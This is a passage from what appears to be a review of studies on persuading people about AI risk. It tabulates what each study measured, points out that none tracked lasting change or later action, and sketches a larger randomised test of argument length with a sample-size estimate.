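| Engagious | A script | Reactions while listening; support for policies | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | One article or video | Awareness, belief and concern | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Three articles on dangers | Belief and general opinion of AI | Not for the dangers, though others read neutral articles |
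| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | Belief, confidence and priority | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Eight weeks of debate | Understanding and belief | No |

None of the researchers checked whether people later did anything, such as give money or write to a politician. Nearly all of them measured opinions immediately after presenting the argument, so they can't say how long the changes lasted. They also didn't test whether people persuaded by a longer version held on to their new belief more firmly, after seeing a good objection, than people persuaded by a short one.

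A proper test of length would take one argument, such as the four-step case, and write it as a sentence, a paragraph and a page, keeping the conclusion and source the same. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of these versions or a dummy passage of matching length. They would ask about understanding, belief and concern that day and again a month later, when they would also ask what people had done in the meantime. Because a page contains more reasons than a sentence, they would also need a page that only reworded the sentence, to separate the effect of extra length from the effect of extra reasons.

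The test would have to be large. Suppose people's estimates typically move about 10 points up or down, mostly at random, and one version raises the average by 1.3 points more than another. Researchers would need more than 900 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Grace and Young had about 45 per argument.
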